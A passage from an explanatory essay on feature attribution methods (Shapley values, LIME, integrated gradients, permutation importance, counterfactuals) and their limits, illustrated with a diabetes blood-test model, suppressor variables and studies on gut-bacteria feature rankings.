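The choice of value function also determines what a score of zero means. A feature that the model ignores always scores zero with marginal averaging, but may not with conditional averaging, as in the body mass index example. In both versions, a feature that the model uses can also score zero, because positive and negative changes can cancel. For a patient with the same reading of 135 but a breakfast of 67.5 grams, the probability is 0.369 with or without the breakfast figure, so C has a conditional Shapley value of zero. Yet entering ten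 more grams on the form would lower the output from 37% to 11%.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) recommends deciding what irrelevance would mean before measuring importance. It distinguishes several kinds of irrelevance: the model's function doesn't depend on the feature, the feature has no association with the target, it adds no information to the other features, the best predictions are as good without it, or changing it would not change the target. The breakfast figure is irrelevant in two of these senses, since it has no association with diabetes on its own and no effect on it. Because it is relevant in the other three, a single column headed "importance" can't describe it fully.

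Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal and a model returns ½·X₁ + ½·X₂. The function depends on both features, but either one is redundant once the other is known. Now suppose the features form a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the target. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. A Shapley value based on prediction error still gives X₁ some credit, because it averages X₁'s contribution over sets of features, including sets without X₃.

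### Gradients, LIME and integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the patient's values. For the patient with C = 110 and G = 135, the output falls by about 0.0001 per extra gram and rises by about 0.0003 per extra unit of glucose, so a tiny change to either number would hardly affect it. The slopes are small because the patient is on the flat end of the curve, where the output is already close to 0. Replacing 110 with 60 would raise the output to 0.66, so the small gradient does not show that the breakfast figure hardly matters.

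Raskutti and colleagues had the same problem with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew saliency maps, in which each pixel's brightness shows the size of its gradient. The maps were almost blank for the images that the network classified most confidently.

LIME, introduced by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, looks at a wider area. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

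Σ (closeness of z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + a penalty for large coefficients

where z runs over the altered copies. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe how the output changes with each feature, on average, in the area that the copies cover.

The slope depends heavily on the size of that area. Suppose the copies vary about as much as real patients do, with standard deviations of 25 grams and 20 units of glucose, and the fit has no penalty. The slope for C is then about −0.005 per gram, nearly fifty times the gradient. Both slopes are right for their own area. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such local models to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on as long as they know where it breaks down. If a LIME coefficient is reported without its area, readers don't know where it stops being reliable.

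Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the input x with a chosen baseline input x′. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way:

IG(j) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Integrated gradients scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They support the statement "Along this path from the baseline, changes in C contributed this much to the difference." The path can pass through steeper regions, which often avoids the problem of the flat curve. In the digit experiment, integrated gradients produced clear values where the saliency maps were blank.

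The average patient is a natural baseline, but it can fail here. This patient has a breakfast of 60 grams and a reading of 115. Subtracting 24 from 115 leaves 91, the same as for our patient, so the two outputs are identical and the path between them stays on the flat part of the curve. Integrated gradients gives C about −0.005 and G about +0.005. The average output over patients is 0.150, but the output for the average patient is 0.0007. If the baseline is instead a patient with the same reading of 135 and an average breakfast, C scores −0.66 and G scores zero.

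### Permutation importance and counterfactual explanations

Permutation importance describes a whole model rather than one output. The analyst shuffles one feature's column so that each patient gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance(j) = average error with column j shuffled − average error with column j intact

Suppose a clinic diagnoses diabetes whenever the ideal predictor's output exceeds 50%. It misdiagnoses about 1.5% of patients. Shuffling the breakfast column (C) raises this to about 9.5%, so C has an importance of 8 percentage points. The clinic can say that *this* model's error stays low only if the breakfast figures are correct.

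The best model that uses only the glucose reading gets about 5.0% wrong, only 3.5 points worse than the model with both features, so a report should not present the 8-point increase in error from shuffling the breakfast figures as their value for predicting diabetes. Shuffling increases the error more because the model still subtracts carbohydrate that the patient never ate. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, measures the smaller loss by fitting a new model without the feature. Raskutti and colleagues show that a LOCO score is zero exactly when the best achievable prediction, within the chosen class of models, doesn't need the feature.

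A counterfactual explanation is a changed input instead of a list of scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the strong version as the closest input that the model classifies differently:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to class(x + v) ≠ class(x)

Any input with a different classification counts as a weak counterfactual, and search programs often find only these. For our patient, changing the breakfast figure alone from 110 to 64 grams pushes the output just past 50%. We can then say, "With 64 grams on the form and the same reading, the clinic's rule would have diagnosed diabetes."

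The closest change is a different one, though, and it depends on a choice of units that is not part of the model. If one gram counts as much as one unit of glucose, the closest change raises the reading by about 16 and lowers the breakfast by about 6 grams. If both are measured in standard deviations, the figures are about 15 and 9. The explanation also doesn't show whether anyone could make the change. Eating less at breakfast would have lowered the reading as well.

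### How far the methods disagree

Four of the calculations above divide up the same output of 0.0007:

| Method | Score of C | Score of G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | −0.184 | +0.035 | −0.149 |
| Shapley value, marginal | −0.325 | +0.176 | −0.149 |
| Integrated gradients from the average patient | −0.005 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the same reading and an average breakfast | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |

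None of the rows contains an error. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about a model that multiplies two features, and conclude that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. *GRANITE* (2026) lists two main sources of disagreement: how methods divide up the joint effects of features, and how they treat correlated features. Both apply to the blood test, because the effect of a gram on the probability depends on the reading, and larger breakfasts come with higher readings.

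Attribution methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues report that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey, summarising that study, put the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

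Recent studies report similar results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model but ordered them quite differently, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. These rankings were for the whole model, and averaging over many predictions might have been expected to reduce the differences. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

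*XALIGN* treats agreement between attribution methods as evidence that a result is not an artefact of one method, but warns that agreement doesn't prove the learned relationship correct or causal. This seems right, but the evidence is weaker when the methods share an assumption. KernelSHAP and LIME, for example, both run the model on combinations of values that may never occur together. Anyone who can recognise these artificial inputs can use them to mislead both methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that researchers have built biased models for which both methods give innocent-looking explanations.

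### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, and plausible if it fits what an expert expects. Plausibility is much easier to check but proves little about faithfulness. A heatmap that highlights a tumour looks convincing even if the network was responding to something else.

One test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. This removes what the network has learned, so a faithful explanation should look quite different afterwards. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe an experiment in which saliency maps for trained and untrained networks looked strikingly similar. They conclude that most of the saliency methods fail the test, while Raskutti and colleagues say more cautiously that some do. A map from a method that fails can show the outlines of the object in the picture whatever the network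 has learned. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

Deletion tests remove the features with the highest scores and check whether the output changes as much as expected from the scores. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues was one such test. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace it with something. For the patient with C = 110 and G = 135, replacing the breakfast with the average of 60 grams raises the output to 0.66, while averaging over the breakfasts of patients with the same reading raises it to only 0.369. The test therefore involves the same choice as the Shapley value, and methods that make this choice the same way as the test tend to do better on it. That may be one reason why, as Sarpong and Commey note, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible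 conclusions about which method is most faithful.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations without needing a known correct one, by comparing models that predict about equally well. It checks whether differences between the models' explanations match differences in how the models respond to changed features. For both LIME and SHAP, about 14% of the pairs to which the check applied failed it. So the explanations usually identify the right top features but sometimes get the direction of change wrong. Agreement between explanations can also be misleading. On wine-quality data, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models and essentially every test case, so another check gave a perfect score only because there were no differences to test.

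Schuster and Boge turn these ideas into two criteria. Let z be an input together with its output, X(z) an explanation of it, and d′ and d measures of how much two cases or two explanations differ. The first criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to one method at a time:

- If d′(z₁, z₂) is small, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) must be small.
- If d′(z₁, z₂) is large, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) must be large.

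The same conditions apply to explanations of similar and different models. The second condition rules out a method that gives everything the same explanation, which is the fault that tests with random weights can reveal. Because the same explanation may occasionally be right for two different cases, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version, which requires only that different cases be unlikely to get the same explanation.

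Methods that pass are then tested for explanatory robustness, which requires several methods with the same goal to give similar explanations of the same case and different explanations of different cases. This order makes sense because unreliable methods could agree by chance. But "the same goal" has to mean something narrower than explaining the same decision. Both versions of the Shapley value explain why our patient's output is low, and they differ because one preserves the correlation between features and the other breaks it. A robustness check that counted this difference as a failure would reject two correct answers. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and they leave it to later experiments to determine how closely the two are related.

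### What attributions cannot guarantee

Better software would not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that is complete and linear. As before, a method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP in its usual marginal form have both properties.

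Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves near an input, for example whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The user sees only the attribution and picks one of two hypotheses. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then for any rule the user might follow,

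specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output. That score depends on the curve's height at x and its average height, but not on whether the curve is rising or falling at x. Bending the curve far from x can produce any average, and therefore any score, without changing its behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They assume that the features are continuous, some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood of x, and the class of models is rich enough to allow such bending, as ordinary neural networks are.

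The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores without already knowing, for example, that the model is linear. Later papers sometimes misstate it as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible, but SHAP has both. It also doesn't show that every attribution is useless, since the methods exactly recover the behaviour of a model known to be linear.

Attribution methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time to measure how the model's output changed. Then they tested whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change, or whether the output changed much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better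 on some of the tabular datasets, where the networks were probably simpler, but no better than guessing on images.

Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk of death. The example of the patient who ate 67.5 grams shows why a Shapley value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

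Günther and colleagues reach a more general result, which they extended in a November 2026 version. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases, beyond what the output alone reveals. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. These explanations become informative once the user knows that the function is simple enough, for instance that the tree is shallow or the slopes change slowly. In the blood test, one output and its gradient describe the model only at a single point, but someone who knows that the log-odds are linear in C and G can use them to reconstruct the entire formula.

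The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. Suppose that a model's output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and that the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials they can design a test that never raises a false alarm and detects the change with probability

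1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect it 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 for ten features, which still takes little compute for many models. Entering 60 grams in place of 110 is the same kind of test, and one can interpret its result without a theory of attribution.

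Even a perfect explanation of one model may not hold for another trained on the same data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this problem from disagreement between methods by applying only SHAP to different kinds of models whose predictions agree. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every feature without ties. The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rely on two interchangeable features in opposite orders, one fixed ranking must be wrong for one of the models.

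Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing. The average doesn't describe any single model, so it is a poor tool for auditing the one a bank uses. This matters less to a scientist who wants to learn about the borrowers, because a ranking that reverses with the random seed is not a finding about them.

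## From the model to associations in the data

Averaging the SHAP values of many retrained models removes scores that arise by chance in training, but some misleading scores remain. In the blood test, every well-trained model subtracts for the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, so carbohydrate would keep its large negative score in all of them, even though it is not associated with diabetes among patients. The explanation is faithful to the models and stable across them, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a finding about patients.

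### An uninformative feature with the larger weight

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features in what they call Example A. Two classes, Y = 1 and Y = −1, are equally common, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The setup is like recording with two microphones. The first is near a speaker but also picks up traffic, and the second is outside the window and picks up only the traffic. The second recording alone doesn't reveal what the speaker said, but it helps remove the traffic noise from the first.

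The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is b·X₂, where

b = Cov(H₁, H₂) / Var(H₂) = c·s₁·s₂ / s₂² = c·s₁/s₂

Subtracting this estimate from the first feature gives

X₁ − b·X₂ = Y + (H₁ − b·H₂)

The remaining noise has variance s₁²·(1 − c²) and is independent of X₂, so X₂ has nothing more to contribute. The best rule predicts the class from the sign of X₁ − b·X₂. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, scale the two weights so that their squares add up to 1:

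w₁ = α,  w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂,  with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

They illustrate the example with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Then c·s₁/s₂ is about 1.012 and α about 0.703, which makes the weights 0.70 and −0.71. The feature that contains no information about the class has the larger weight in absolute value. Including it reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288 and the share of wrong predictions from about 13% to 3%.

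The size of a weight depends partly on units. If each feature is measured in standard deviations, the weights are about 0.94 and −0.50, so X₂ no longer has the larger weight in absolute value. But its weight is still far from zero, and no choice of units would make it zero.

The blood test has the same structure, with the glucose reading (G) as X₁ and breakfast (C) as the suppressor X₂. In the log-odds formula, 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.72, an increase of one standard deviation in glucose (about 20) raises the log-odds by 8, and an increase of one standard deviation in breakfast (25) lowers them by 4. Someone reading these weights would conclude that breakfast matters half as much as glucose and protects against diabetes.

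The covariance between breakfast and the output's log-odds gives a very different impression:

Cov(C, log-odds) = 0.4·Cov(C, G) − 0.16·Var(C) = 0.4·250 − 0.16·625 = 0

Patients who ate a lot have higher readings, and the model subtracts exactly that excess. Lowering only the carbohydrate figure on one patient's form raises that patient's output, but patients who ate small breakfasts do not get higher outputs than patients who ate large ones. Both facts are about the function, but only the second depends on the real patients it is applied to.

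### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn this into a test for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if every feature to which it gives a significant non-zero score is associated with the target:

the score of Xⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The implication runs only one way, so a method can overlook associated features and still have the property. A method that scored every feature zero would have it trivially. The property is a minimum requirement, and Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on it whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, discover relationships or choose what to change in the world.

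Most popular methods lack it. Wilming and colleagues derived a formula for each method's scores in Example A. With the variances and correlation above, some of the formulas give these values:

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
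| Shapley value, marginal, for a case with X₁ = 1.5 and X₂ = 1 | 1.05 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, conditional, for the same case | 0.58 | −0.23 |

LIME fits a linear model to a function that is already linear, so its coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, so the result for X₂ is zero only if its value equals the baseline. The closest counterfactual to the case in the table has X₁ = 1.26 and X₂ = 1.24, so it changes the uninformative feature as much as the informative one. A partial dependence plot shows the average output when one sets a feature to the same value for everybody, and for X₂ it slopes downwards. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition to the list, which both pass a network's output back through its layers and divide it among the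 inputs.

For Shapley values, the result depends on the value function. The conditional version gives X₂ a non-zero score, even though Chen and colleagues called this version true to the data, because X₂ changes the expected output once X₁ is known. Breakfast got a non-zero score in the blood test for the same reason.

Wilming and colleagues also try a value function based on R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. If they calculate every share from the one trained model, by multiplying each feature's weight by its correlation with the target, X₂ scores zero. If they instead train a separate model for every set of features, X₂ gets a positive score. Adding it to a linear model that already has X₁ raises the explained share from 56% to 78%, and X₂'s Shapley value is half of that gain.

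Three other methods, which need data as well as the model, give X₂ a score of zero. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, as in the breakfast calculation above. An M-plot shows the average output among cases that actually have a given value of the feature. The feature importance ranking measure, or FIRM, is the standard deviation of that average.

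Methods for finding associations in the data have to use the data as well as the model, because the same function can be the best model for quite different data. Suppose that the noise in the two features were independent and equally strong, and that X₂ averaged −1.012 in the first class and +1.012 in the second, while X₁ averaged 1 and −1. X₂ would then be slightly more informative than X₁, and the best linear model would again have weights of 0.70 and −0.71. A method that looks only at the function must give X₂ the same score in both situations. Using a simple model doesn't solve this problem, because people can read the two weights without knowing what they mean.

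Deletion tests of faithfulness can't reveal the problem. Removing X₂ from the model in Example A raises its error from 3% to 13%, so the test confirms that X₂ is important. A method that correctly reported no association would look unfaithful.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Formulas for two features don't show how much the problem matters with many features and limited data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. A pattern that depended on the class appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and random noise covered the whole image. A linear classifier could use the upper-right corner to remove the distractor from the upper-left corner, which made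 the upper-right pixels suppressors.

The researchers had built the images, so they knew which pixels were associated with the class. They measured how often a randomly chosen informative pixel scored higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong, the classifiers made almost no mistakes, but LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation even gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

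Pattern's success is less impressive than it looks. It measures how each pixel varies with the classifier's output, and the answer key marks the pixels that vary with the class. These are nearly the same when the data are linear and the classifier is accurate. The other methods' poor results are more informative because they show that extra data and an almost perfect classifier do not solve the problem.

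In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the idea to neural networks. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does. It then replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the linear model's output across nearby real training cases. They tested it on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64-by-64-pixel images containing Tetris-like shapes. In one scenario the class determines which shape appears, in another the class depends on the combination of two shapes' signs, and in a third the shapes move and rotate. Smoothing the background noise turns pixels near a shape into suppressors.

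PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the second and third scenarios, except when the shapes moved and the noise was smooth, where two simple edge detectors did as well or better. An edge detector processes only the image and would return the same map for any model, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that a method explains anything about the network. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the result to the shapes' sharp outlines, and the edge detectors did fail on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. The comparison also gave every method an advantage it wouldn't have in real research, because Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answer on separate images. A scientist looking for unknown relationships has no such answer.

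### A correct score, wrongly read

A defender of attribution methods can reply that none of these scores is wrong. The weight of −0.71 is a fact about the function, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about the data. Wilming and colleagues also distinguish the features that influence a model from those related to the target. In Example A, both features influence the model, but only X₁ is related to the target.

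The reply is right, and claims about the model can be useful. An engineer who wants to save money on microphones needs to know that removing the outdoor one would quadruple the errors. A method that scored X₂ zero would be harmful for that decision.

But many people use attributions to answer other questions. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, encouraged this kind of reading. In its example, the explanation highlights a patient's sneezing and headache as reasons for a diagnosis of flu, and the doctor uses this to decide whether to trust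 the model. To do so, the doctor has to compare the highlighted symptoms with what is known about flu, and this comparison fails if the explanation of a good model may also highlight things unrelated to flu.

Even an auditor who is interested only in the model may learn less from an attribution than expected. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use an association between the attribute and work performance, or it may use the attribute to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. For instance, if one group scores lower on an entrance test for reasons unrelated to the job, a model can correct the scores by adding points for that group. An auditor can't distinguish this correction from discrimination by the attribution alone. A law that forbids any use of the attribute would treat both models alike, but an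 auditor who wants to know whether the attribute makes the outcome unfair has to look at the data.

### Why scoring features one at a time is not enough

One remedy is to check each feature's association with the target separately. This correctly shows that X₂ in Example A and breakfast in the blood test are not associated with the target, but it misses features that are informative only in combination.

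The standard example is exclusive-or. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, X₁ and X₂ are 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Y is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads. Whatever the first coin shows, Y is 1 half the time, and the same holds for the second coin. Each feature is therefore independent of Y, although together they determine it. Pattern, M-plots and FIRM would give both features a score of zero for a model that predicts Y perfectly. A method that gave both features nonzero scores would describe the data sensibly but would lack the statistical association property.

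This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, because they hope, among other things, that XAI will find a disease's dependence on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. Exclusive-or removes the association completely only when there is an exact balance, which is probably rare. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, Y is 1 in 40% of cases when the first coin shows heads and in 60% when it shows tails, so an association appears. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, though, the association would be so weak that a study would need a great many cases to detect it.

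Gjølbye and colleagues combine exclusive-or with a suppressor. They draw three independent quantities s₁, s₂ and d, and define

X₁ = s₁ + d,  X₂ = s₂ − d,  X₃ = d

The class is the sign of s₁·s₂, so the best classifier uses the sign of (X₁ − X₃)·(X₂ + X₃). Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all give X₃ substantial scores, while PatternLocal gives almost all the importance to X₁ and X₂, as most people would want. However, X₁ and X₂ are not individually associated with the class either, so PatternLocal also fails the strict form of the property. The property was designed for single features and needs a different version for combinations.

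The proof that X₃ gets exactly zero also has a gap. The covariance of X₃ with the local linear model is Var(d)·(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero because the gradient's three components satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The proof assumes that the features vary together near the explained case as they do in the whole dataset. That is roughly true in a wide neighbourhood, but in a very narrow one the correlations nearly disappear, and PatternLocal returns scores proportional to the original weights, including the one for X₃.

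A better statistic cannot fully solve the problem, because different causal structures can produce identical data. Suppose two switches, X₁ and X₂, control a hall lamp, Y, which is on when exactly one switch is up. In a second case, a sender encrypts a secret bit Y by flipping it whenever a random key X₂ is 1, and transmits the result as X₁. If people set the switches at random and the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each combination of X₁, X₂ and Y has the same frequency in both cases. But the second switch helps determine whether the lamp is on, while the key has no influence on the secret and only helps decrypt X₁. Whether X₂ is merely a suppressor therefore depends on the causal structure, which is why methods such as Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley use causal knowledge.

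### Starting from a question about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues begin with a question about the phenomenon and then work out which calculation on the model would answer it. The usual order is to compute a score first and then ask what it means.

Their reason is that auditing a model differs from using it for scientific inference. An auditor may want to know how the model responds to impossible combinations of inputs, or what a single weight does. A scientist can use only the model properties that correspond to something in the phenomenon. In many traditional models, every part has such a counterpart. For example, each mass in Newton's equations represents the mass of a body. The parts of a neural network usually don't have such counterparts. One unit in an image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat only the whole trained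 model, not its individual parts, as a representation of the data. They use the term "property descriptor" for a calculation that uses the whole model to answer a question about the data.

They apply this to the network that predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades. A researcher wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, and the procedure has five steps:

1. **Put the question into a formula.** Let Y be the mathematics grade and P the Portuguese grade. The researcher asks for E[Y | P], the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.
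2. **Check that a perfect model could answer it.** The model m with the lowest possible squared error returns E[Y | X], the expected grade given all of a student's attributes X. Averaging it over students with the same Portuguese grade gives E[m(X) | P] = E[Y | P]. The answer therefore follows from m together with the distribution of the other attributes among those students.
3. **Define the descriptor.** Apply the same average to the trained model m̂, which gives E[m̂(X) | P]. The calculation has to be continuous, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
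4. **Estimate it from the available data.** The researcher averages the network's predictions for the students with each Portuguese grade. To have enough students at every grade, she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by one, two or three points up or down. She justifies this by noting that students' performance varies from day to day and that teachers grade inconsistently.
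5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** Model error arises because the network is not the perfect model, and estimation error because the evaluation data are limited. Retraining the network and resampling the data show how much the answer varies.

The descriptor in the third step is the M-plot under another name, which is one of the methods that assigned zero to the suppressor in Example A. In the blood test, the M-plot for breakfast would be a flat line at 15%.

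The straight line that Freiesleben and colleagues fitted to the two grades has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Students whose Portuguese grades differ by five points have expected mathematics grades about 3.9 points apart, and the data are compatible with anything from 3.2 to 4.6. This interval assumes that the relationship is a straight line.

The network requires no such assumption. Its curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only when Portuguese grades are between 8 and 17. The confidence band is narrow in that range. Few students fall outside it, and the band there is too wide to conclude much from the flat ends of the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error.

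The network has a lower squared error on new students than the line (8.9 against 16.0), so it is a better guide to E[Y | X]. The lower error doesn't show that the relationship between the two grades is curved. The network used all the attributes and the line used only one, so most of the gain may come from the other attributes.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence band requires an unbiased learning algorithm, meaning that the average of its models over many training sets would match the perfect model. Nobody can test this assumption, and it will often be false because many common techniques deliberately bias a model towards simpler functions. Resampling the same students can also understate how much new students would change the result.

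A simpler objection to the grades example is that it illustrates the procedure without showing a need for it. Anyone with the students' records could average their actual mathematics grades at each Portuguese grade, without training a network. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when more reliable means are available. They consider a model most useful when the features are easy to collect but the target is expensive to measure or lies in the future. For example, a model trained on a few thousand patients with known outcomes can estimate expected outcomes for many more.

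Their approach also resolves an apparent contradiction. Freiesleben and colleagues list conditional Shapley values among the methods that can answer questions about the data, while Haufe and colleagues list them among those that lack the statistical association property. Both are right, because there are two different questions about patients here. The first is whether diabetes becomes more or less common with larger breakfasts, and it does not. The second is how much the breakfast figure improves a prediction based on glucose, and it reduces the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. A suppressor's non-zero score can correctly describe the data, provided that those who report it state which question it answers.

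The same approach helps with exclusive-or. E[Y | X₁] and E[Y | X₂] are both constant, but E[Y | X₁, X₂] shows the pattern. However, the researcher has to think of examining the pair. With 1,000 genes there are 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would produce many false discoveries unless the researcher corrected for the number of tests.

Researchers more often report a feature's average absolute SHAP value, usually with no measure of uncertainty. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for it. They define the score for the true relationship E[Y | X] instead of for one trained model, so the interval describes associations in the data. Inserting a trained model's predictions into the formula would bias the result, because flexible models approach the true relationship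 too slowly as data accumulate. They add terms to correct this bias, and replace the absolute value with a smooth approximation because the usual methods don't work with its sharp corner at zero.

These intervals require that mixing values from different people produces combinations that could occur. They also use the marginal value function, so suppressors affect them in the same way. In the blood test, a large enough sample would give breakfast an interval well above zero. The researcher could then be confident that the score is not due to chance, but would still not know whether breakfast and diabetes are associated.

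### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Ranking features also causes problems when several models predict equally well, which is the situation behind Caraker and colleagues' impossibility proof. The effect can be large in practice, as in research on gut bacteria, where biologists often treat the top-ranked features as candidate markers for a disease.

In *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 8,500 samples from 24 datasets, mostly to distinguish healthy people from people with a disease. They prepared the data in eight ways. Some versions kept each species' share of the bacteria in a sample, or a mathematical transformation of that share, while the presence-absence version recorded only whether the species was there. They used each version with three algorithms: random forests,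 which average many decision trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors; and the elastic net, a linear method.

With random forests, presence-absence data, which leaves out the quantities, gave predictions as good as or better than the alternatives. But the models relied on different bacteria. When Karwowska and colleagues compared the 25 species with the highest average absolute SHAP values, the presence-absence list shared only about half of its species with the lists based on quantities. Random forests and the elastic net also shared about half of their top 25 species for most versions of the data, although they agreed more on presence-absence data.

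An overlap of half is far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of 25 from 300 species would share about two. So the rankings reflect something about the disease, but a laboratory that tested all 25 species on one list would have tested a substantially different set if its analyst had made another reasonable choice.

Random forests and the elastic net disagreed even though they were trained on the same data, which is stronger evidence of instability than the difference between models trained on quantities and models trained on presence-absence data. Whether a species is present and how much of it there is are different facts about a patient, and either could matter without the other, so some of the second difference may reflect real biology. Models trained on quantities gave more weight to common gut bacteria such as *Prevotella copri*, while models trained on presence-absence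 data gave more to species such as *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, which can cause disease.

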